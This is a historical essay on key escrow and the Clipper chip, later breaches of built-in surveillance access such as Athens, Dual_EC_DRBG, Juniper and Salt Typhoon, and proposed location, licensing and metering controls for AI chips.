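Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, asked whether any system could safely do what the police wanted. The eleven authors were cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Bellovin, Diffie, Rivest and Schneier. They worked out what any system that met governments' published requirements would need, rather than testing a particular product.

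The police wanted to obtain keys for both calls and stored files within two hours, at any time of day, in every country, and without the user's knowledge. Any such system needs one or more secrets that can unlock users' data. Its operators have to guard these secrets for years while keeping them ready for quick release to many different police forces. Splitting the keys or using many small agents would move the risk without removing it. Abelson and colleagues concluded that building such a system was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field," and that it might cost many billions of dollars.

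They also disputed the claim that business needed the same system. A company that loses the key to a file can usually wait until the next day, has no reason to hide the recovery from its employee, and would rather keep the spare key itself. It never needs to recover a signature key, because it can cancel the old one and issue another. A third party with a copy of the signature key could sign contracts in the owner's name, and the owner could disown a genuine signature by blaming the third party.

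"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" was hardly a neutral source, since several of its authors had campaigned against Clipper, and it gave no detailed calculation of the cost. But anyone could check its reasoning against the government's published requirements. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had coordinated the study, later said it stopped the government from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us."

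### Foreign buyers and governments

Foreign buyers had good reason to refuse Clipper. Two US agencies would hold the keys, and the NSA told the National Research Council that it could have access to the keys for "legitimate foreign intelligence targets." A German manufacturer competing with an American one would have had to trust the US government not to treat it as a target. The council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy equipment that the US government had openly said it could access.

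They could also buy encryption elsewhere. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, which was lobbying against export controls, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES. These counts do not show how well the products sold, but an official advisory committee reported in 1998 that the export controls had helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption companies.

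Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that escrow might have been made acceptable abroad. The keys for a product sold in Turkey, for example, could have been held there, subject to Turkish courts. He thought nobody had examined industry's claims closely, and that nobody would have relied on the NSA for market research. Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, had designed a similar system, in which each user had a trusted third party and the third parties shared a secret key. But governments would still have had to agree on whose agents to trust and when to release keys, and the United States failed to reach such agreements with individual countries.

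The US government next tried to win support for key escrow through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In early 1996, the OECD set up a group of experts with an Australian chairman and gave it a year to draft guidelines. The head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit usually led the American delegation.

France supported key escrow. Britain did too at first but became reluctant after Labour took office in 1997. According to Jarvis and Martin, Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. The Japanese delegates asked what would prevent criminals from using their own encryption. The German government had little interest in restricting companies that profited from the limits on their American competitors.

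The OECD's *Recommendation concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, adopted on 27 March 1997, favored encryption developed by the market in response to users' needs. It said that national policies may allow lawful access to readable text or keys, but must respect the other principles as far as possible. It advised governments to weigh the benefits for public safety against the cost and the risks of misuse and technical failure, and explicitly took no position on whether they should pass laws on access.

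The OECD left each government free to introduce escrow, so Marc Rotenberg, by then president of EPIC, overstated the outcome when he later recalled that it had "explicitly rejected" the American proposal. But the outcome was still a defeat for the administration, which wanted a common international system so that escrow would not put American products at a disadvantage. The European Commission was more critical in October 1997, warning that people who feared monitoring through key access might prefer to stay in "the anonymous off-line world."

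### Congress and the end of the export limits

Congress was divided for most of this period. In 1996 Leahy proposed a bill to relax export controls and set rules for escrow agents, and Senator Conrad Burns of Montana proposed one to ban mandatory escrow, but neither passed. In 1997 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have allowed the export of strong encryption if similar products were available abroad. Freeh lobbied against it, and a House committee replaced the text with a version that would have restricted encryption within the United States too. Senators Bob Kerrey and John McCain proposed a bill to encourage key escrow.

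The administration gave up its bargain with industry before the two years were over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it relaxed the rules on 56-bit encryption in 1998 and retreated from the key recovery requirements. By then many customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

The administration still hoped to limit stronger encryption through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 33 countries. In December 1998 the members agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control those with longer keys. But each country applied the agreement as it saw fit. Publicity about Echelon, a US-led network that intercepted international communications, soon convinced many Europeans that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from American spying.

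In 1999 all five House committees with jurisdiction over SAFE approved it, but in conflicting versions. Schneier noted in *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* that McCain had reversed his position and introduced a bill to relax export controls. Supporters did not have the votes to override a veto, but the administration no longer wanted to fight over the issue. On 16 September Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which kept future changes under its control.

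The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and could ship after thirty days if the government had not replied. People who published free source code online only had to notify the government. Companies still needed a license for many sales to foreign governments and for products that protected large communications networks. In July, after the European Union removed its own internal controls, the United States stopped requiring licenses for exports to the EU and nine other countries.

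### Why key escrow failed

The chip failed several years before the policy did. Private buyers had largely ignored Clipper by the end of 1995, but the government kept trying to get key recovery into exported products until 1998. The two failures may therefore need different explanations.

Public protest was strongest in 1993 and the first half of 1994, but the government adopted the standard anyway. Protest probably had more effect on what the government could do next, because it made banning other encryption politically risky and gave key escrow such a bad name that officials stopped using the term. Baker did not think privacy groups could have won alone, but he considered them formidable together with Silicon Valley.

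Based on the dates, the flaw Blaze found could have influenced Gore's letter. But Gore gave other reasons for changing course, and the later software schemes did not depend on the LEAF's checksum. The flaw also gave customers little reason to avoid Clipper, since it did not expose their calls. None of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed considered it decisive.

There is little evidence for Crypto Museum's claim that PGP and similar free programs caused the chip's early death. PGP was hard to use, and Denning thought it had "no impact at all" on the policy. McConnell remembered it as "background noise." A stronger case is that cheap encryption software in general doomed Clipper's expensive hardware, as Blaze believed. Diffie and Landau add that open-source software made export controls harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add strong encryption to programs exported from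 the United States without it.

Lost markets and foreign refusal are the same explanation, since American companies feared losing sales because foreigners would not accept escrow. Jarvis and Martin conclude that this was the main cause. They approached 55 people and interviewed eleven of them in early 2021, more than twenty years after the events. Some interviewees had worked for industry and might have exaggerated its influence, but McConnell and Denning, who had been on the government's side, both named industry as probably the biggest factor. The timing is also consistent with this conclusion, since the administration began dropping its key recovery requirements within a year of the European Commission's criticism.

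Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed. He thought the main cause was a series of court rulings, together with public anger about privacy. In April 1996, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. But a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar case a month earlier. McConnell recalled that the briefings he sent to senior officials and the President never mentioned the cases as relevant to key escrow.

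Lost exports explain the end of key recovery better than they explain the failure of the Clipper chip. Clipper products had favorable export treatment from the start, but neither foreigners nor Americans bought them. The high price, the small demand for secure telephones and distrust of the escrow agents are enough to explain the lack of buyers, though the sales figures cannot show which mattered most.

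The police also had little evidence to answer the economic argument. Denning, who had defended Clipper throughout, told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto." The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would have strong security only if manufacturers could export it. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled that the government also gave way because, if foreigners were going to buy strong encryption anyway, it preferred them to buy an American product rather than an Israeli, Russian or French one that it knew nothing about.

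## What happened to access systems that were built, 1994–2026

So few people used Clipper that its history contains almost no evidence about abuse. Nobody is known to have stolen an escrowed key, but there was little reason to try. Other systems with built-in access, including telephone networks, firewalls and encryption standards, have had millions of users, and several attracted intruders.

### CALEA: access to the signal

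In October 1994, eight months after the government adopted the Clipper standard, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the successor to the FBI's failed 1992 telephony bill. The act required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. Congress authorized $500 million to help them change older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

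CALEA is a declared form of access, and it differs from Clipper in two ways. First, the carrier controls the access, because one of its employees has to take part in activating each interception. Second, a carrier has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so Congress guaranteed the police access to the signal without guaranteeing that they could understand it.

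The new interception functions were hard to build securely. The computer scientist Susan Landau later wrote that Richard George, the former NSA technical director, had told her that the NSA tested CALEA-compliant switches intended for the Defense Department and found security problems in every one submitted. This is one official's recollection, and it does not show that anyone exploited the problems.

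### Athens, 2004–2005

The best-documented abuse of a lawful interception function happened in Greece, where CALEA did not apply but the equipment worked in much the same way. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from parliamentary depositions and technical records.

Vodafone Greece used Ericsson telephone switches. One part of Ericsson's interception software copied calls and sent the copies to the police. A separate, optional part let the phone company's staff enter court orders and kept a record of them. An auditor could compare wiretaps against that record, and a wiretap without a matching order would be a sign of abuse. Vodafone received the copying part in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the optional part. Its staff therefore had no ordinary way to order or check the wiretaps that its network could now carry out.

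In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. The software used the copying function to send calls from about 100 phones to prepaid "shadow" phones, and hid itself from the operators. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Even with the management system, an audit might have missed the intrusion, because the software kept its list of tapped numbers outside the registry that the audit would have examined.

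The tapping went unnoticed for more than five months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson reported the unauthorized software on 4 March. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders before the police could locate the shadow phones. Vodafone also lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

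Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. The intruders needed rare knowledge of Ericsson's software, but many developers in Athens had it because a local company wrote much of the code. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, which made American involvement a serious allegation, though no court has tested it.

Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper's LEAF, discussed the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (Blaze, 2007). In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis summarizes Blaze's view that interception interfaces built into a network become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin agreed and also stressed logging and procedure, both of which Vodafone had handled badly. The case supports both points, because the intruders did not have to write the function that copied calls, and better records would have given investigators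 a much better chance of finding them.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

A device makes its encryption keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating these numbers. The NSA had designed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding the number from the result is infeasible on a well-chosen curve. The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and, in simplified form, does the following in each round:

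1. It computes the point sQ and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.
2. It computes the point sP and uses its first coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees the output and reconstructs sQ, which takes at most about 2^16, or 65,536, guesses because the generator withholds 16 bits. Multiplying by d then gives

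d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The shortcut requires knowing d. The standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly pointed out this possibility in August 2007, but the method stayed in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in one of its software toolkits. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an agency program to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it from the standard.

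Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA put a backdoor in the generator. Most cryptographers agree, and the design, the unexplained points and the leaked documents are strong evidence. But nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number d, and there is no public record of the NSA using it to read a message. Unlike Clipper's, this backdoor was secret, so users had no chance to refuse it.

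Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer, had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own point Q in its NetScreen firewalls since 2008. In December 2015 Juniper announced that a code review had found unauthorized changes. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. If the intruder had generated the new Q from a known d, they could decrypt traffic that companies and agencies sent through the firewalls. Juniper had believed that a second generator would make any weakness in the first harmless, but because of a programming error the second one never ran.

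The substitution went unnoticed for more than three years. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a hacking group working for the Chinese government. The attribution is plausible but depends on unnamed sources. There is much stronger evidence that the intruder needed to change only a constant, because the product already contained a random number generator that could hold a backdoor. With a small change, an outsider can exploit a design that only its maker was supposed to be able to exploit.

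### The unexplained seeds

Dual_EC_DRBG also made people more suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published elliptic curves for digital signatures, and some of those curves now help secure much of the web. Each curve came from a "seed," an arbitrary string that a standard procedure converted into part of the curve's equation. The procedure was meant to prove that nobody had picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But the NSA had provided the seeds without explanation, so it could in theory have tried many seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break.

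The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds in 1997 from a joke phrase that he later forgot, along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." People tried for years to find the phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) explained that they had failed because the seeds came from an ordinary random number function that somebody had started with the current time.

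Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed it the same day by rewriting the procedure and obtaining the published seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This greatly limits what the NSA could have done. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the choice toward a hypothetical class of weak curves, which would have needed about 70 bits of freedom, or 2^70 possible choices. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^26. Valsorda also allowed for any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time:

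2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30

That is about a trillion times too few. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, for reasons still unexplained, but the allowance of 16 curves more than covers the difference.

People had good reasons to trust the curves before October 2026. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns, but that the speculation still damaged confidence in sound systems. A sentence in the standard about where the seeds came from could have prevented most of the speculation. AI chips have also come under suspicion without proof. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its products.

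### Salt Typhoon and the American carriers

News outlets reported in early October 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered the networks of American telephone and internet companies. The group is known as Salt Typhoon, a name given by Microsoft. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, confirmed that the intruders had:

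- stolen customers' call records
- compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals," mostly in government or politics
- copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests

According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), Salt Typhoon breached several carriers' CALEA or "lawful intercept" systems, which hold the government's wiretap requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such requests to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that CALEA systems also contain orders to surveil foreign powers and their agents. The official would not say which of those records the hackers had reached.

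Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the wiretap systems had become "an open door for Chinese intelligence," according to the committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. But an FBI official said that the CALEA systems were not necessarily the way in, and that at two of the victims the intruders had been elsewhere in the network first. Cantwell also blamed weak passwords and equipment that carriers had left unpatched for seven years. The evidence supports calling the intercept systems a target, but it does not show that carriers without them would have kept the hackers out.

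Some of the damage could have happened without CALEA. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, and an intruder deep inside a network may be able to intercept unencrypted calls and messages by other means. But carriers had the lists of wiretap targets because they have to carry out court orders.

It is unclear how long the intruders went unnoticed in each network. The FBI began investigating in late spring 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a joint advisory by American and allied agencies in August 2025 traced the worldwide campaign back to at least 2021. Removing the intruders has also been difficult. One senior official quoted by The Record could not say "with certainty that the adversary has been evicted." In February 2026 the FBI's Michael Machtinger still described the threat as ongoing (CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'*, 2026).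 He expected the group to keep the stolen data "in perpetuity" (Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts*, 2026).

The US government is confident that China was responsible for the Salt Typhoon hacks. In January 2025 it imposed sanctions on a Chinese individual and a Chinese company for their alleged roles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). The same briefing noted that the hackers' methods had not been made public, so outsiders have had to rely largely on officials for information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* criticizes the administration for never leading a concerted effort to establish what had happened.

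In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this does not prove that its owner helped the hackers. The *Global Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the Communist Party, called the findings politicized and technically unsupported, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*.

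The other disclosure came on 19 November, when a lawsuit by EPIC forced the release of a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. It warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that hackers breached at least nine carriers, including Verizon and AT&T. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. Gallagher's sources weaken that argument, though it may still be right. Two former officials said the hackers had not entered through SS7, an old signaling protocol that was one of the weaknesses in the report, and one of them said the hackers had used it only for some early reconnaissance.

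The government has had trouble protecting its own surveillance records too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). The department's notice to Congress did not identify the intruder or specify what data had been taken. The breach is relevant to Clipper because both of its escrow agents were federal agencies, which would have had to keep the keys secure for as long as people used the chips.

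### *Keys Under Doormats* and the official replies

In July 2015, well before Salt Typhoon, fifteen security specialists published *Keys Under Doormats*. Many of them had written the 1997 report on key recovery, and they reconsidered the problem after the FBI again asked for access to encrypted phones and messages. They concluded that the risks had grown, for three main reasons.

The first concerns forward secrecy, in which devices create temporary keys and delete them after use, so that somebody who steals a phone today cannot decrypt messages it sent last month. Exceptional access would undo this protection because it requires keeping a key, or some means of recovering it, for investigators. With Clipper, for example, one permanent unit key could decrypt every call a chip had ever made.

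Their second reason was complexity. Every new feature can interact with others in ways its designers do not foresee, and a function meant to work in secret would be hard to test. The third was that concentrating the access keys would make whoever held them a target for criminals and foreign governments. The specialists also asked how a company should respond when many countries, including repressive ones, demanded the same access.

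These are strong reasons to expect trouble, but they do not prove that safe access is impossible. The specialists had no detailed proposal to examine and challenged governments to supply one.

James Comey, then the FBI director, responded to such objections in the Senate the same week. He accepted that the problem might be too hard to solve, but was not convinced that the technology companies had really tried. Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates said the government did not want to hold the keys and preferred that companies keep the ability to answer warrants. That would have avoided a central government database like Clipper's, but each company would still have had to guard its own means of access. In October 2015 Comey said the administration would not seek legislation for the time being.

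In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, offered a more specific reply. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, leaving the encryption intact. Critics answered that the company would have to make its app mislead users about who was in the conversation, and that people could no longer rely on it to identify the person at the other end. The proposal avoids the key database that troubled Blaze, but it adds a function that an intruder or a dishonest employee could misuse, as happened with the call-copying function in Athens.

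US Attorney General William Barr challenged the standard of proof in 2019. He argued that no security is perfect, that ordinary consumer products do not need the protection given to nuclear launch codes, and that society should weigh a small added risk against unsolved crimes. This is a fair way to pose the problem, but the argument holds only if the added risk is small, and Barr had no measurement of it.

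### The British order to Apple

In January 2025, according to the *Washington Post*, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. The government issued it under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which forbids companies to reveal such orders.

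In February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build the access the government had ordered. This left British customers with Apple's ordinary backups, which Apple holds the keys to and can hand over under a valid warrant. The government therefore gained potential access to more data at home, even without the new mechanism. Apple also challenged the order before a special tribunal, which in April refused to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

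In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a second order in September, this time limited to British users. The feature was still unavailable to them at the time of the report. American officials had objected to a foreign government demanding access to an American product, much as foreign buyers had objected to Clipper in the 1990s.

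### Benefits and frequency

These cases, including Athens and Salt Typhoon, are a selection of failures, and it would be wrong to judge lawful interception only by them. It also had many uses that attracted little attention. For example, the US federal courts' annual report linked the 3,194 wiretaps of 2010 to more than 4,700 arrests. Not all of these arrests depended on CALEA, since carriers could have tapped some of the lines without it and investigators usually had other evidence.

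These cases cannot show how often built-in access is abused. Calculating a rate would require the number of interception systems in service, how long each had operated and how many had been breached. Published data do not provide this information. Salt Typhoon entered the networks of at least nine American carriers, but Nextgov/FCW gives no exact number for those whose intercept systems it breached.

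Known cases probably undercount the abuses. Investigators found the Athens software because of a fault in an update, and Juniper took more than three years to find its altered code. A more careful intruder might never have been noticed. But failed attacks do not make the news either, and neither do carriers that have kept their intercept systems secure for thirty years. So the cases show that capable intruders look for built-in access and sometimes get it, including at large companies and the FBI, but they do not show that every such system will eventually be breached.

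## Designs for governance features in AI chips, 2023–2026

Researchers have published several designs that would put location checks, metering and off-switches into AI chips.

### Export controls and limits on training

The most immediate reason for wanting such features is that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It introduced the controls in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023. They cover chips above certain performance thresholds and machines for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them.

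BIS can refuse to license a sale, but it has much less control over what happens to a chip after it is sold. The chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a data center, and someone can divert it at each step. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers must infer it from the schemes investigators have discovered. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies smuggling routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian ports.

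Smugglers can deceive inspectors who visit data centers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers.

Governments may also want to limit how people use chips, wherever the chips are. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that no government has an independent technical way to check the totals developers report. This gap would matter more under a treaty. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that rival states will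 not restrain their AI development unless they can verify that others are doing the same, and that they are unlikely to agree on an inspector they all trust with their secrets. Some proposals even call for a global halt to large training runs, which chips would help enforce.

Export controls mainly require knowing where chips are, but a treaty on training would require knowing what they compute, which is much harder to find out.

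### Location verification by signal delay

Most proposals for locating a chip measure how long it takes to answer a message, because satellite navigation signals often do not reach inside data centers and are easy to fake. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

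Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) × 200 km per millisecond

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives a limit of 5 × 200 = 1,000 km. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner has permission to use the chip in Malaysia. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use 1,500 km as the limit, which still excludes Hainan.

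Real cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by its reply time. The owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. That helps a smuggler if the inspector accepts slow replies, but not if the chip must prove it is near its approved site, because a slow reply then counts as a failure.

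Using several landmarks narrows the area. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a demonstration in which a start-up located an Nvidia H100 data center chip to within 500 km by programming it to exchange messages with Google data centers. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell which building a chip is in or, near a border, which country.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, location verification does not reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald's paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the same range and adds less than $1 million for developing the firmware, the low-level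 code that runs the chip. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. It assumed only several dozen landmarks, which explains much of the difference.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough outside assessment. It compares five groups of tracking methods, including video inspections, inventory tools and mailing chips in for inspection. It requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concludes that only signal delay and physical inspection meet all four criteria.

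CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Signal delay found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspection in every scenario. This is good evidence that signal delay should come first, though it does not show that either method is worth the money. CSET concluded that signal delay would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce useful leads, but that its shortcomings had received too little attention.

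The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Landmarks would have received no reply from those chips. An inspector who treated missing replies as suspicious would also flag chips that were offline for innocent reasons, such as faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data center GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms a year from faults alone, unless owners reported each replacement.

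The method also cannot identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

Location verification is the closest of the four designs to general use. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of it for exported chips, and Nvidia already requires some foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

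### Offline licensing

A location check produces a report, and someone then has to decide how to respond. Under offline licensing, the chip itself stops or slows down unless the owner regularly obtains a new license. The license is a short signed message, so the owner can carry it to a chip with no internet connection.

In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed doing this in firmware, using security hardware that AI chips already have. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, later described this as the fastest way to introduce an off-switch backed by hardware, but one that could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain the two existing protections that such a design could use:

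- Secure boot makes the chip refuse any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, so the owner cannot write a version without the license check.
- Rollback protection makes the chip refuse older versions, so the owner cannot go back to signed firmware from before the check existed.

Neither protection forces an owner to install the new firmware. The manufacturer could include it in new chips, but the owner of an older chip could keep running the old version, which lacks the licensing feature. Licensing would therefore apply to existing chips only if their owners agreed to the update or needed it for some other reason.

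A license can carry almost any condition. The issuer might renew it only if the chip has passed a location check, or only if auditors have seen evidence that the owner is following limits on training. This evidence could come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce signed records of the software it has loaded. The owner could still run other software without these records, but would then risk losing the license.

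Ansari describes a version from the research institute RAND in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. The owner could still run simple tests but could not train a large model. RAND compared this design to Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features after purchase. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can control functions in chips it has sold. It is weaker evidence that the lock would be secure, because Intel's customers have much less to gain from defeating it than a smuggler with thousands of AI chips.

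Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI and recommends pursuing offline licensing now, alongside more ambitious designs.

### Metering by a guarantee processor

A license check can stop a chip but cannot detect what the chip is doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a second, smaller processor to monitor the chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the main reports on the idea.

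In the full design, the AI chip and the small processor, the "guarantee processor," share a sealed enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can measure the computation and check it against a set of rules. It then signs a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations." The data, the model and the exact number of operations can stay private.

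Counting operations on one chip is not enough. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each of which performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they reach the European threshold in

10^25 / (10^4 × 5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

Each chip has then performed only 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the total. The guarantee processors must therefore exchange authenticated messages, identify which chips contributed to the same model, and add up their counts without counting any work twice.

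The owner could choose to use a FlexHEG only to prove things to other people, but the guarantee processor could also enforce rules. For example, it could block a training run above a certain size unless the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities. It could also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. FlexHEGs are more powerful than a simple license because the rules can depend on the content of the work and can change after the sale.

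Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open so that owners and governments can look for backdoors. They suggest comparing the published plans with scans of randomly chosen chips, or putting guarantee processors from three manufacturers in each device and letting the majority decide. Either method would make a hidden backdoor harder to introduce, though using three processors also adds parts that could fail.

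Nobody has yet built the complete system, but a prototype exists for a small part of it. The prototype measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements give clues about the type of work the chip is doing and are hard to falsify without altering the hardware. The prototype does not sit in the chip's data path or enforce rules. Certified enclosures already exist that erase their secrets when someone opens them, but they protect small security processors. An enclosure for an AI chip would have to release much more heat without giving an attacker a way in.

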